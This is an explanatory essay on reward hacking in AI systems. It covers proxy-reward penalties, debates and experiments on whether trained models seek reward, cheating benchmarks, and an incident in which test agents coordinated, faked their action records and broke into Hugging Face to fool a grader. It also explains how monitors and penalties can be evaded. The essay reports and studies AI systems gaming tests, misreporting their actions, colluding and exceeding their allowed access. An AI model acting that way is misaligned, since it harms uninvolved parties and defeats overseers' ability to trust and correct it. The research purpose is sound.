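The rule can stop too early because the developer doesn't know on which side of north the true reward lies. If the second fence had run 60 degrees to the east, following it would have gained 0.94 units of true reward per metre, but the rule would still have stopped. The guarantee fails if the real angle is larger than θ, so a small θ is unsafe, but a large one makes the rule stop almost at once. Calculating the direction of travel is practical on a small grid, where a program can list every situation, but not for a language model.

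Developers of language models test the system at intervals against something they trust more than the score, such as human judges or problems with known answers. This works when results worsen gradually and the tests cover the kind of work that gets worse. Skalse and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which true reward collapsed suddenly while the proxy kept rising, so a developer who tests too rarely may miss the peak. A developer who compares thousands of versions and keeps whichever does best on the trusted test is also optimising that test, which makes it another proxy, though choosing among finished versions usually optimises much less strongly than training does.

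### Training against the worst plausible reward

In *Correlated Proxies* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan assume that the proxy has a known correlation r with the true reward across the behaviour of a reference policy, such as the system before training. They call it reward hacking when optimising the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the reference policy.

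Their method, ORPO, penalises distance with the square root of the chi-squared divergence, χ². You calculate χ² for the three answers by squaring each new probability, dividing it by the old one, adding up the results and subtracting 1. χ² penalises behaviour that used to be rare much more heavily than KL does. Moving all the probability to Gans's bad answer gives a KL of 3.9 and a χ² of 49. Moving it all to the good answer gives a KL of 0.7 and a χ² of 1.04.

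Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, ask for a stronger guarantee. They consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them:

max over π of min over R of J(π, R).

This is a zero-sum game between the learner, which picks a policy, and an imagined adversary, which picks a reward function from the permitted set. As with the footballer's 66 percent, the learner gets a result that no permitted choice can reduce. But nobody in the real situation opposes the learner. The designers want it to succeed, and they imagine an adversary because they don't know exactly what success is.

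The adversary also drops out of the final calculation. Liu and colleagues solve its problem with algebra and show that the learner should maximise

r·P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²).

P is the policy's average proxy score, measured in standard deviations above the reference policy's average. If the true reward is in the permitted set, the policy's real improvement, in standard deviations of the true reward, is at least the worst-case improvement across that set. Optimising for this worst case amounts to adding another penalty for distance from the reference policy, whose size depends on how much the designer trusts the proxy.

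In Gans's example, the adversary can choose between only two sets of quality values, because only two have the given average and spread and a correlation of 0.88 with the scores. In the real set, the third answer has quality 0.4. In the other, it has quality 1.43, which is impossible for a probability, but the method doesn't rule it out. The learner's best choice is to give the good answer 95.5 percent of the time and the third answer 4.5 percent, because this mixture does equally well in both cases. Its real quality is 0.878, better than the 0.862 that the KL penalty reaches at its ideal setting. ORPO reaches 0.875. With only three answers, the adversary has very little choice, so the example makes both methods look better than they are.

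Liu and colleagues tested their method in five simulated settings, including traffic control, pandemic policy and a chatbot. It beat ORPO on worst-case reward, which it was trained to improve, and was competitive with ORPO on true reward. The experiments therefore give clearer evidence of a better worst-case guarantee than of better ordinary results. The chatbot test used a larger language model in place of the true judge, as in 2022.

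The guarantee depends on r, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way yet to choose its best value. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose monitoring. For ORPO, the choice relied on the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have. If r is too high, the true reward may fall outside the permitted set, in which case the guarantee no longer applies. If r is too low, the learner misses real improvements.

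Behaviour that the reference policy never shows is a harder problem. A correlation measured on boats that race around the course contains no information about circling in a lagoon, so the adversary can make circling there arbitrarily bad. A learner that followed the method exactly would stay out of the lagoon, but it would also avoid any new shortcut that was better. In practice, a neural network has to estimate how unusual each action is, and it makes mistakes. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with ORPO still did things the reference policy never did, although training the estimator for longer made this much rarer. They excluded runs with such behaviour from the average rewards and reported its frequency separately.

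## Whether systems trained on points come to pursue points

In Hamilton's scenario, the drone kills its operator because it wants points. Alex Turner, who had earlier proved the theorems on power-seeking, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training a system on points usually won't make it want them.

### What reward does to a system

Turner calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. His reasons for not expecting such systems start from what reward does inside the training algorithm. In the simplest algorithm of the kind he had in mind, each attempt changes the system's internal numbers θ by

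Δθ = η · r · ∇ log π(a | s).

Here η is the step size, r is the reward, and the last term is the direction of change that makes action a more likely in situation s. Suppose a cleaning robot puts a piece of rubbish in the bin with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θ)) and otherwise leaves it. The number θ starts at 0, so the two actions are equally likely. The robot uses the bin and earns 1 point. With η = 1, θ rises to 0.5, and the chance that the robot uses the bin next time rises from 50 to 62 percent. The reward only sets the size of the change, so the robot doesn't need to detect the reward or know that rewards exist.

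Training therefore strengthens whatever led the robot to the bin, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. It would also strengthen thoughts about reward if the robot had any, but Turner asked why the robot would have them. If the rubbish lay in a room with blue walls, nobody would expect the trained robot to tidy up in order to see the walls.

Later the robot may learn that a person gives each reward by pressing a button, and that it could press the button itself. Turner thought that a clever robot with strong tidying habits would leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, and less rubbish would end up in the bin. Omohundro argued that agents tend to protect their current goals, and in this case that tendency would discourage the robot from pursuing reward.

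Training keeps whatever scores highly, which can include systems that aren't trying to score highly. If an agent earns reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for seeking reward, reaching the goal and approaching red things. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, but it produced people who mostly care about other things. The theorems that guarantee a reward-maximising policy don't settle the matter either, because they require far more exploration than any real system could survive. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself.

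Turner limited his argument to methods that adjust behaviour directly, without planning. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagreed and held that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Game programs that search ahead seem to support Gwern's view. KataGo looks for moves that raise its estimated chance of winning, and its training rewards winning.

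### Why training might favour attention to the grader

Turner also conceded that if an agent trains on many different tasks, all of them might reinforce thinking about reward, while each reinforces its own skills only narrowly. This concession matters more now than it did in 2022. If a developer trains a model equally on 1,000 kinds of task, a habit that helps only with sonnets gets stronger in one attempt in 1,000, but a habit of working out what the grader will check could help in every attempt. Turner added that the same training selects just as strongly for systems that simply do the tasks.

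Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, make the opposing case more strongly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They argue that attending to the grader earns high reward under almost any reward function, so more training should make models more likely to discover this strategy and rely on it.

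Imperfect grading strengthens their argument. If every grader were perfect, a system that pursued the task would earn the same as one that pursued approval, so training would favour neither. But if 3 percent of the tests accept only a fake solution, the system that pursues the task can earn at most 97 percent of the points, while the one that pursues approval can earn them all.

Language models also differ from Turner's robot in that they learn about tests, graders and rewards from text before they receive any points, so training can strengthen reasoning about graders that they are already capable of. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed the effect of this earlier learning.

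The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because a model could be reward-seeking without being one of Turner's reward optimisers. Reward-seeking means choosing actions because they are expected to score well with the grader, whatever the task was meant to achieve. Højmark and colleagues include both systems that value approval for itself and systems that want it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that some related motives are at least as plausible as a desire for reward on the current task, and that they carry different risks.

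Reward-seeking doesn't always lead to reward hacking, since a reward-seeker whose grader checks the work well may do honest work.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A system that pursues the task and one that pursues approval behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, researchers have to change what the system expects the grader to reward. Stating a new preference in the prompt doesn't work reliably, because models can treat the statement as a test. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a model decided to side with the user because it expected graders to reward that choice.

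They changed models' beliefs through further training instead. For each copy of a model, they generated roughly 9,200 invented documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers, that presented false claims as fact. One copy trained on documents in which the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python) while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy trained on documents in which these preferences were reversed. The documents never described how an AI system responds to the preferences, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

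The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the two copies:

gap = R(grader wants f, user wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, user wants f),

where R is how often the model's code has feature f. If the first copy writes comprehensions in 80 percent of its answers and the second in 30 percent, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model with fixed habits has a gap of zero. The opposed preferences are necessary because a model that heard only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing. Højmark and colleagues saw this happen in early trials.

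They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved from early to late in a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law, on three questions of coding style and 14 sets of tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training against all three. Pairings without the grader changed much less, so it is unlikely that later versions were just better at absorbing documents. The growth was clear on two of the four main task sets and mixed on the other two.

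Coding style is harmless, so another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it could finish its coding task only with that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| What the documents described | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
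| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

By these rounded figures, the early version's odds of breaking its promise were about twice as high after the first set of documents as after the second, and the late version's were about 68 times as high. The documents showed that the late version would mostly keep its promise if the grader rewarded honesty. They didn't teach it to be dishonest, since it had broken its promise about 87 percent of the time before it saw any of them. A second test, about falsifying regulatory reports, produced the same pattern.

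A strong attachment to finishing tasks could explain the 87 percent, since breaking the promise finished the task. It can't easily explain the 9 percent, because there the task was the same and the leadership wanted it done. A transcript described in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, is closer to Turner's definition. A user asked a late version for a random odd number, while a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model answered 4. The researchers selected that transcript, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

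They checked the method on models whose leanings they knew. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the largest gaps always favoured the party that the version was trained to please. On three other task sets, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. They also tested two models that the nonprofit Redwood Research had trained until they passed coding tasks by rewriting the tests. On the comprehension question, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For the second model, Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for Redwood's version and 2 for the original.

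The o3 result comes from one training run of one family of models, and mostly from short tasks. The researchers also needed many attempts to make the documents effective, so a gap of zero in a new model might only mean that the documents had not changed its beliefs. A participant in the online discussion of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* asked whether the method works partly because no developer yet uses it in training. If developers began to reward models for a small gap, the gap would become another proxy that training optimises.

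Measurements inside other models support the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has distinct internal representations for tasks that are easier and harder to hack. During training, the model reasoned more about graders without showing this in its written output. When researchers intervened against its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less training reward, so some of its reward had depended on that representation.

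### When training rewards loopholes

Redwood's models had earned points for hacks, and they became more sensitive to graders in general. The Romanian news site Financiarul, drawing on a Fortune article, describes a related experiment that Anthropic ran in 2026. The company trained a model on tasks with known loopholes that let it collect the reward without doing what the task required. After it was repeatedly rewarded for using the loopholes, the model was more willing to break rules in new simulations. In one cybersecurity exercise, it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the correct answers.

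The experiment used deliberate loopholes and repeated rewards, so it can't show how often ordinary training has such effects. But it is evidence against the idea that a rewarded shortcut stays confined to the task where the model learned it.

Rewarding the same action can affect a model differently depending on whether the prompt permits it. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier studies in which rewarding open hacking led models to misbehave on unrelated prompts. They note that inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for or allows the hack, can partly prevent this, though unwanted effects can remain. Turner's account offers a plausible explanation. The points reinforce whatever produced the hack, which may be following instructions when the prompt allows it and breaking rules when the prompt forbids it. If so, the reward function alone doesn't determine what a system learns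 to pursue.

### Copying a shortcut that passed

Information about what passes a check can also change behaviour without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a Harvard Business School preprint, reports 17 experiments with coding agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution fails. Agents had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

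When agents running the model GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of their teammates' code, in which an automatic check labelled each submission accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

The file gave agents both working code and information about what the check accepted, so either could explain what looks like reward-seeking. Vaid separated these by changing one detail at a time. When a single agent saw no code, only a sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests is accepted, it cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Team agents with an empty file and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. Information about the grader was apparently enough to produce cheating, though an agent might also read the sentence as permission.

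In another experiment, a line added to the file stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the colleague. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent, which suggests that approval mattered, but about two-thirds of agents still used a method they had just learned would be punished. That would be odd if they were pursuing the grader's approval, and it fits better with a tendency to reuse whatever solution is in front of them. An AI reviewer that read the code didn't stop the copying either. It rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats also cheated.

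The effect carried over within a conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on a second problem 70 percent of the time, even though the file was now empty. Agents whose first file had also been empty cheated 32 percent of the time. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent, so most of the effect did not carry over to a new conversation.

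Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. With no failures in 84 runs, its true failure rate in this setting could still be as high as about 3.5 percent. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may partly explain this, but tested only one of Anthropic's models. Hu and colleagues found a different ranking in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), where Claude Opus 4.7 copied hacks from other agents' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. They also point out that copying a hack takes both ability and willingness, so a model may copy few hacks because it lacks the ability.

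### Comparing models

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured cheating more broadly in *CheatBench*. Most of the researchers work at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. They gave nine AI agents assignments in ten categories, from mathematical research to board games, and usually planted a clue to forbidden help. In one assignment, the agent has to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken, but hidden data in the image file points to another file containing the coordinates. The agent is counted as cheating if it tries to open that second file, even if it fails, but not if it only notices the clue.

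The tenth category, sycophancy, instead measures how far a model shifts a probability estimate towards the user's stated opinion or interests. Phan and colleagues average the ten scores with equal weight. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest average, at 11 percent. Muse Spark 1.3 followed at 39, Claude Fable 5.1 at 46 and GPT-6 Astra at 47, and the other five agents scored between 70 and 78.

These averages hide large differences. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0 in five categories and 62 percent in mathematical research, where cheating meant opening an archive containing a claimed proof. A different choice of categories could easily have changed its average. Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 41.6 percent across nine categories in its developer's own harness and 96.6 percent in a general-purpose one.

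Phan and colleagues mostly leave the prohibition unstated. For example, an assignment may be part of a job interview, and they expect the agent to infer that it should do its own work. They argue that if they listed forbidden actions, the benchmark would become a test of following instructions, and the agent could guess that someone was checking. But leaving the prohibition unstated makes some of the labels debatable, because many users who asked for a proof would be happy for the agent to find an existing one.

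Adding a reminder such as "Don't cheat!" to the prompt sometimes reduced cheating substantially, but Gemini 3.8 Flash scored higher with one of the reminders. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on the benchmark, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes manage the problem effectively. An explicit instruction may also explain the contrast between Claude Opus 5.5's perfect record in Vaid's experiment, which had a written rule, and its 62 percent in mathematics, though the tasks differ in many other ways.

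The security company Gray Swan published another comparison in December 2026 as part of its Frontier Hazard Tracker. According to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, the company looked for models that bypass their rules to get a higher score without completing the task. Three systems appear in both comparisons.

| System | CheatBench | Frontier Hazard Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
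| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |

Both evaluations put Claude Opus 5.5 far below the other two models, which is some evidence of a real difference between them. But the percentages aren't comparable. CheatBench counts failed attempts to read a planted file and forecasts bent to please a user, neither of which clearly fits Gray Swan's description. The scenarios also differ, and a benchmark with more tempting clues would produce higher rates from the same models.

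Gray Swan's lowest figure was 0.8 percent, for GPT-6.2 Astra. Comparing this with the 47 percent that GPT-6 Astra scored in CheatBench does not show that the newer model had almost stopped cheating. Gray Swan used 25 scenarios. If it had run each model through each scenario once and scored the result yes or no, every figure would be a multiple of 4 percent, so it must have repeated runs or given partial scores. Repeated runs measure behaviour in those 25 scenarios more precisely, but provide no information about behaviour in other scenarios.

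### What a low rate can mean

Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities to cheat that they planted, and some agents miss those opportunities. On matched tasks, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than newer ones. Ability explains part of the difference, because the older models found fewer of the clues, but they also cheated less often after finding one.

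An agent that finds the clue and doesn't use it may be pursuing the task, or it may have learned that graders punish cheating. Models may well recognise these tests. Financiarul reports that when Apollo Research examined GPT-6 Astra, the model identified in its reasoning that it was under evaluation in about 41 to 51 percent of cases. If models behaved well only when they suspected a test of honesty, they should cheat less when they voiced that suspicion. Phan and colleagues found no such drop. This is only weak evidence against the second explanation, because finding a planted clue could itself cause the suspicion, and agents that never found one had no chance to cheat.

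Reading a model's reasoning also doesn't settle whether it is pursuing points. In one run, Claude Opus 5 stated that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs and opened them in its next action. A model can also act on what it expects from a grader without writing that down.

Højmark and colleagues' method is the best available way to tell these explanations apart, and researchers could apply it to models that score well on cheating benchmarks. They would train copies of a model such as Claude Opus 5.5 on documents that give opposite accounts of what the grader rewards and what the user wants, then give each copy a coding task with a faulty test. The explanations predict different results.

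| What the documents describe | Pursues what the user wants | Pursues the grader's approval | Has a fixed habit of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both want an honest report | Reports the fault | Reports the fault | Reports the fault |
| Grader rewards a pass, user wants a report | Reports the fault | Fakes a pass | Reports the fault |
| Grader rewards a report, user wants a pass | Fakes a pass | Reports the fault | Reports the fault |

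Existing benchmarks mostly resemble the first row, where all three systems look equally honest. The second row identifies the reward-seeker. The third separates a system that serves the user from one with a fixed habit of honest reporting, which is the safer trait when the user wants a fake. On Turner's account, we would expect that habit from training that consistently rewarded honest reports.

If the model's behaviour didn't change in this experiment, either its habits could be fixed or the documents could have failed, so the experiment needs a control. Researchers could give the same documents to a version of the model deliberately trained to please graders. If that version changed its behaviour and the original didn't, the original's honesty would probably not depend on the grader. About 300 runs for each set of documents, roughly the number in the promise experiment, would be enough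 to detect a difference of 10 percentage points. Some of the tasks should have no explicit rule, because Claude Opus 5.5 did worst on those.

A large gap would establish reward-seeking as Højmark and colleagues define it. To test Turner's stricter claim, researchers would have to give models a different choice, between finishing a task for no marks and leaving it undone for full marks. They would have to offer that choice across many kinds of work, to models that had not been trained or told to maximise reward, and see whether the models reliably took the marks.

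## When a score rewards working against people

In Colonel Hamilton's story, a drone attacks its operator because his vetoes deprive it of points. In July 2026, AI agents taking a test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, an uninvolved company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for ways to get a cheat past their grader.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an AI system can break into software. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a program with a known security flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the instructions allowed only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. The three investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI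 systems, and Redwood Research, and spent six days at OpenAI examining records of the incident.

ExploitGym's developers estimate that roughly 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible because the specified flaw doesn't let anyone reach the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models before the incident.

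OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. Some that were stuck discovered they could leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. About 1,200 agents came to use this message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything.

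Based on the published ExploitGym paper, the agents expected the grader to read the record of their actions and disqualify any agent that had not used the specified flaw, so they didn't simply submit a calculated flag. Agents that had seen such a flag called themselves "poisoned" because it now appeared in their records. To defeat the check, they tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, alter their records, and find out how the grader worked.

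On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. Over the next three days, about 700 agents joined an attack on the company. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

Doan and Anderson report in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm* that ExploitGym's developers expected models to look for shortcuts and designed a way to detect them. But OpenAI's own version of the grader looked only at the flag and lacked the check the agents expected. An agent could have received full marks on the first evening by submitting the flag it had calculated.

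### What the agents were after

Early reports described a search for answers. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the agents were looking through Hugging Face's datasets for material that would let them pass. OpenAI's technical report in August also described agents trying to find solutions online. The records partly support this, since the hunt for credentials began when an agent sought access to a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar test.

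Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked. By the time of the attack, the agents could already calculate the flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal. They hoped to use records of other ExploitGym runs to work out how the scorer judged them.

In October, Financiarul, retelling a Fortune article that cited *The New York Times*, reported that the agents had attacked to hide their cheating. The records also support part of this account. At least 20 percent of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their records. About 7 percent of the records contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another, but all the fakes the investigators found were small tests.

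These last two accounts fit together, because the agents wanted to understand the grader so that they could make a cheat look like honest work. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave a similar explanation in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). She said the agents kept coordinating after they had the answers, and turned their attention to the system that would score them and might catch them.

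"Hide" is misleading if it suggests hiding from people. Whenever Wijk and colleagues saw agents reason about altering records, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. The agents also wrote out their plans in their reasoning, which a person could have read. However, the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the material. They warn that its summaries may be too charitable and that they can't rule out that it lied.

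### The same mark for failing and for being caught

Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors analysed how the test was marked. According to Financiarul's report of their analysis, an agent that couldn't solve a task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. Trying to cheat therefore carried no extra penalty, and Knox thinks this was probably one reason for what the agents did. The agents believed they were being marked this way, although OpenAI's grader would not have caught them cheating.

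Suppose an agent has a task that it can't solve. A success pays 10 points and a failure pays 0. If the agent cheats, the grader catches it with probability p. Let c be the number of points it loses when caught, and a the number it earns by admitting failure. Cheating pays better on average when

10(1 − p) − cp > a, which means p < (10 − a)/(10 + c).

| Caught cheating | Admitting failure | Cheating pays better if |
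|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | p is below 1 |
| −10 | 0 | p is below 0.5 |
| 0 | 3 | p is below 0.7 |
| −10 | 3 | p is below 0.35 |

In the first row, an agent does better by cheating even if the grader catches 99 cheats in 100. With a penalty as large as the prize, the agent breaks even when the grader catches half of all cheats, and adding 3 points for honestly admitting failure lowers that share to 35%. If the grader catches only one cheat in ten, a penalty alone has to reach 90 points to deter cheating, but 60 is enough if the agent also gets 3 points for admitting failure.

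The same calculation shows why impossible tasks are the dangerous ones. If the agent in the last row of the table had an even chance of solving the task honestly, and could still admit failure afterwards, honest work would average 6.5 points. Cheating would beat that only if p were below 0.175.

The message board fits this pattern. Of the tasks that agents discussed there, 93 percent were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) also lists evidence that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck. But stuck agents also work for longer, and OpenAI found that agents with more time to reason were more likely to reach the board, so some of the 47-fold difference may come from extra time to explore.

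### What the arithmetic assumes about the agent

On the simplest reading, the agent estimates p, works out the average score for each option and picks the higher one. Some models behave a little like this. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking* reports that GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro cheated less when they had a workable alternative, and cheated more as the penalty for using that alternative rose. Smaller models, including o3-mini, showed no sign of this calculation and often took the alternative even when the penalty was as large as the one for losing.

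An agent that makes no calculation can still end up cheating, because training does something equivalent. Let x be the chance that an agent stuck on an impossible task cheats instead of admitting failure, with x = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), as for Turner's cleaning robot. If cheating earns A points on average and admitting failure earns B, the average change in θ after one attempt is

η · x(1 − x) · (A − B).

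Training makes cheating more common whenever A is larger than B, the condition in the table, even if the agent doesn't know p. The agent has to cheat occasionally for this to happen, since the change is zero when x is zero. A habit of honesty formed before this training therefore leaves less cheating for the points to reinforce.

ExploitGym was a test, so its scores didn't train any models. Points could only have affected the agents through their expectations or through habits from earlier training, and OpenAI found such habits. One agent in training had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the testing tool, copied the hidden original and earned a reward. Another had to set the time on a social media post through an interface that didn't allow it, so it took administrator control of its machine to change the time, and training rewarded that too.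 Such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack.

Some of what happened in July doesn't look like agents maximising their own scores. Agents on the board volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would give others useful information. Agents acting as recruiters told poisoned agents that they had no score left to lose. An agent that expected 0 either way would lose nothing by helping, but that didn't give it a reason to help. OpenAI trains its models to work in teams on some tasks, and it thinks the unauthorised cooperation began as a generalisation of that training. A few agents declined to join the attack because they judged it unethical.

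Instructions also mattered. When OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the system prompt and surrounding software from ChatGPT, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Changing the prompt doesn't change how an impossible task is scored, so Knox's equal marks may be one cause of the attack, as he suggests, but not the only one. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face* argues that the agents were gaming the grader, but concedes that earlier evidence of reward-seeking in OpenAI models doesn't prove it.

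The sum also leaves out everyone except the agent and the grader. The agents lost no points for breaking into Hugging Face, so in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms the company's security was an omitted attribute.

### The incentives that penalties create

A penalty makes cheating less attractive but escaping detection more valuable. Without a penalty, an agent that is going to cheat gains 0.1 points for each percentage point by which it lowers p. With a penalty of 10 points, it gains 0.2.

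It also matters which behaviour is penalised. If a grader deducts points only for a submitted cheat, an agent can search for a way round the grader without penalty and admit failure if it finds none. The agents in July spent days on research before submitting anything, and their search harmed Hugging Face. To deter such searches, a grader has to penalise the attempt, which means examining what the agent did along the way as well as its answer.

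Graders that look for misconduct sometimes wrongly flag honest solutions. If an honest solution scores 10 points normally but −10 when flagged, and the grader flags it with probability f, it is worth 10 − 20f points on average. At f = 0.35 that is 3 points, no more than the agent could get by giving up. Such mistakes are likely because misconduct is hard to distinguish from a legitimate shortcut, and OpenAI notes that finding a shortcut is often what a user wants.

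Penalties can also teach a model to hide its cheating. Live Science's *Punishing AI doesn't stop it from lying and cheating* describes an earlier OpenAI experiment in which one model monitored another's written reasoning during coding tasks. The researchers warned that if developers strongly supervise that reasoning directly, a model can learn to hide its intentions and keep cheating.

The July agents were very careful about what the record of their actions showed, but not about what their reasoning showed. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on reasoning. Investigators could therefore see clearly what the agents were planning, and OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. A developer who penalised agents in training based on the monitor's verdicts might lose that warning.

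### Paying for an honest admission

Another weakness of giving credit for admitting failure is that it rewards giving up. Suppose success earns 10 points, and continuing to work on a task uses time or computing power worth 1 point. With no credit, the agent should continue if its chance of success is above 10 percent. If admitting failure earns 3 points, success is worth only 7 more than stopping, so the agent should stop once its chance falls below about 14 percent. That is a small change, but a credit of 8 points would raise the threshold to 50 percent.

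Developers could award points only when the task is impossible, but they often don't know which tasks are. OpenAI intended none of its training tasks to be impossible, but some were, because files were missing or websites were blocked. An unsolved task may also be hard rather than impossible.

Suppose OpenAI had treated its 198 unsolved tasks as impossible and awarded 3 points for identifying each one. An agent that declared all 898 tasks impossible would have averaged 0.66 points per task without doing any work. Deducting 1 point for each mistaken claim would lower that average to −0.12. But if a stronger model then solved one of the 198, the rule would reward other agents for falsely calling that task impossible. A developer can reduce this problem by breaking some tasks that models are known to solve, so that at least part of the answer key is reliable.

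### What a test measures when models cheat

Evaluators also have to decide how to count cheating, and their choice can change how capable a model appears. One common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. The figures below are for an imaginary model.

| Result | Four-hour tasks | Sixteen-hour tasks |
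|---|---|---|
| Solves the task honestly | 50% | 20% |
| Cheats successfully | 20% | 30% |
| Fails | 30% | 50% |

The model's time horizon is four hours if cheats count as failures and sixteen hours if they count as successes. If the evaluator excludes those attempts, the success rates become 62.5 and about 29 percent, and the horizon is about seven hours. None of these figures clearly measures the model's real ability, because the model might have solved a task it cheated on if it had been unable to cheat.

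The choice hardly matters when cheating is rare. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, 38 of 2,912 attempts by fourteen models included an effort to exploit the scoring. The benchmark checks work against its own clean copy of the source code, and no effort to tamper with the grader raised a score. Eight other exploits earned some points, but resetting those attempts' scores to zero lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points.

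That reassurance doesn't apply to every test. Phan and colleagues found that how much cheating they measure depends on which tools an agent may use and how the grader behaves. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that METR saw models altering tests and scoring code in software evaluations, often successfully, and that Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online.

OpenAI ran ExploitGym to learn how well its models could break into computer systems, but neither a lenient nor a strict grader would have measured this. A grader that accepted calculated flags would have recorded successes for agents that had not broken into anything, while a stricter one would have recorded failures for agents that had found previously unknown flaws in a real company's systems.

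### How OpenAI has changed its scoring

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders give credit for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This resembles the last row of the first table, with a lower p and a positive a, though OpenAI has not published the number of points. OpenAI is also adding reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour across its reinforcement learning, and building training tasks that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

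Other changes keep the scoring the same but make it more likely that someone notices misbehaviour. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its stronger models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. After an alert of the most severe kind, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

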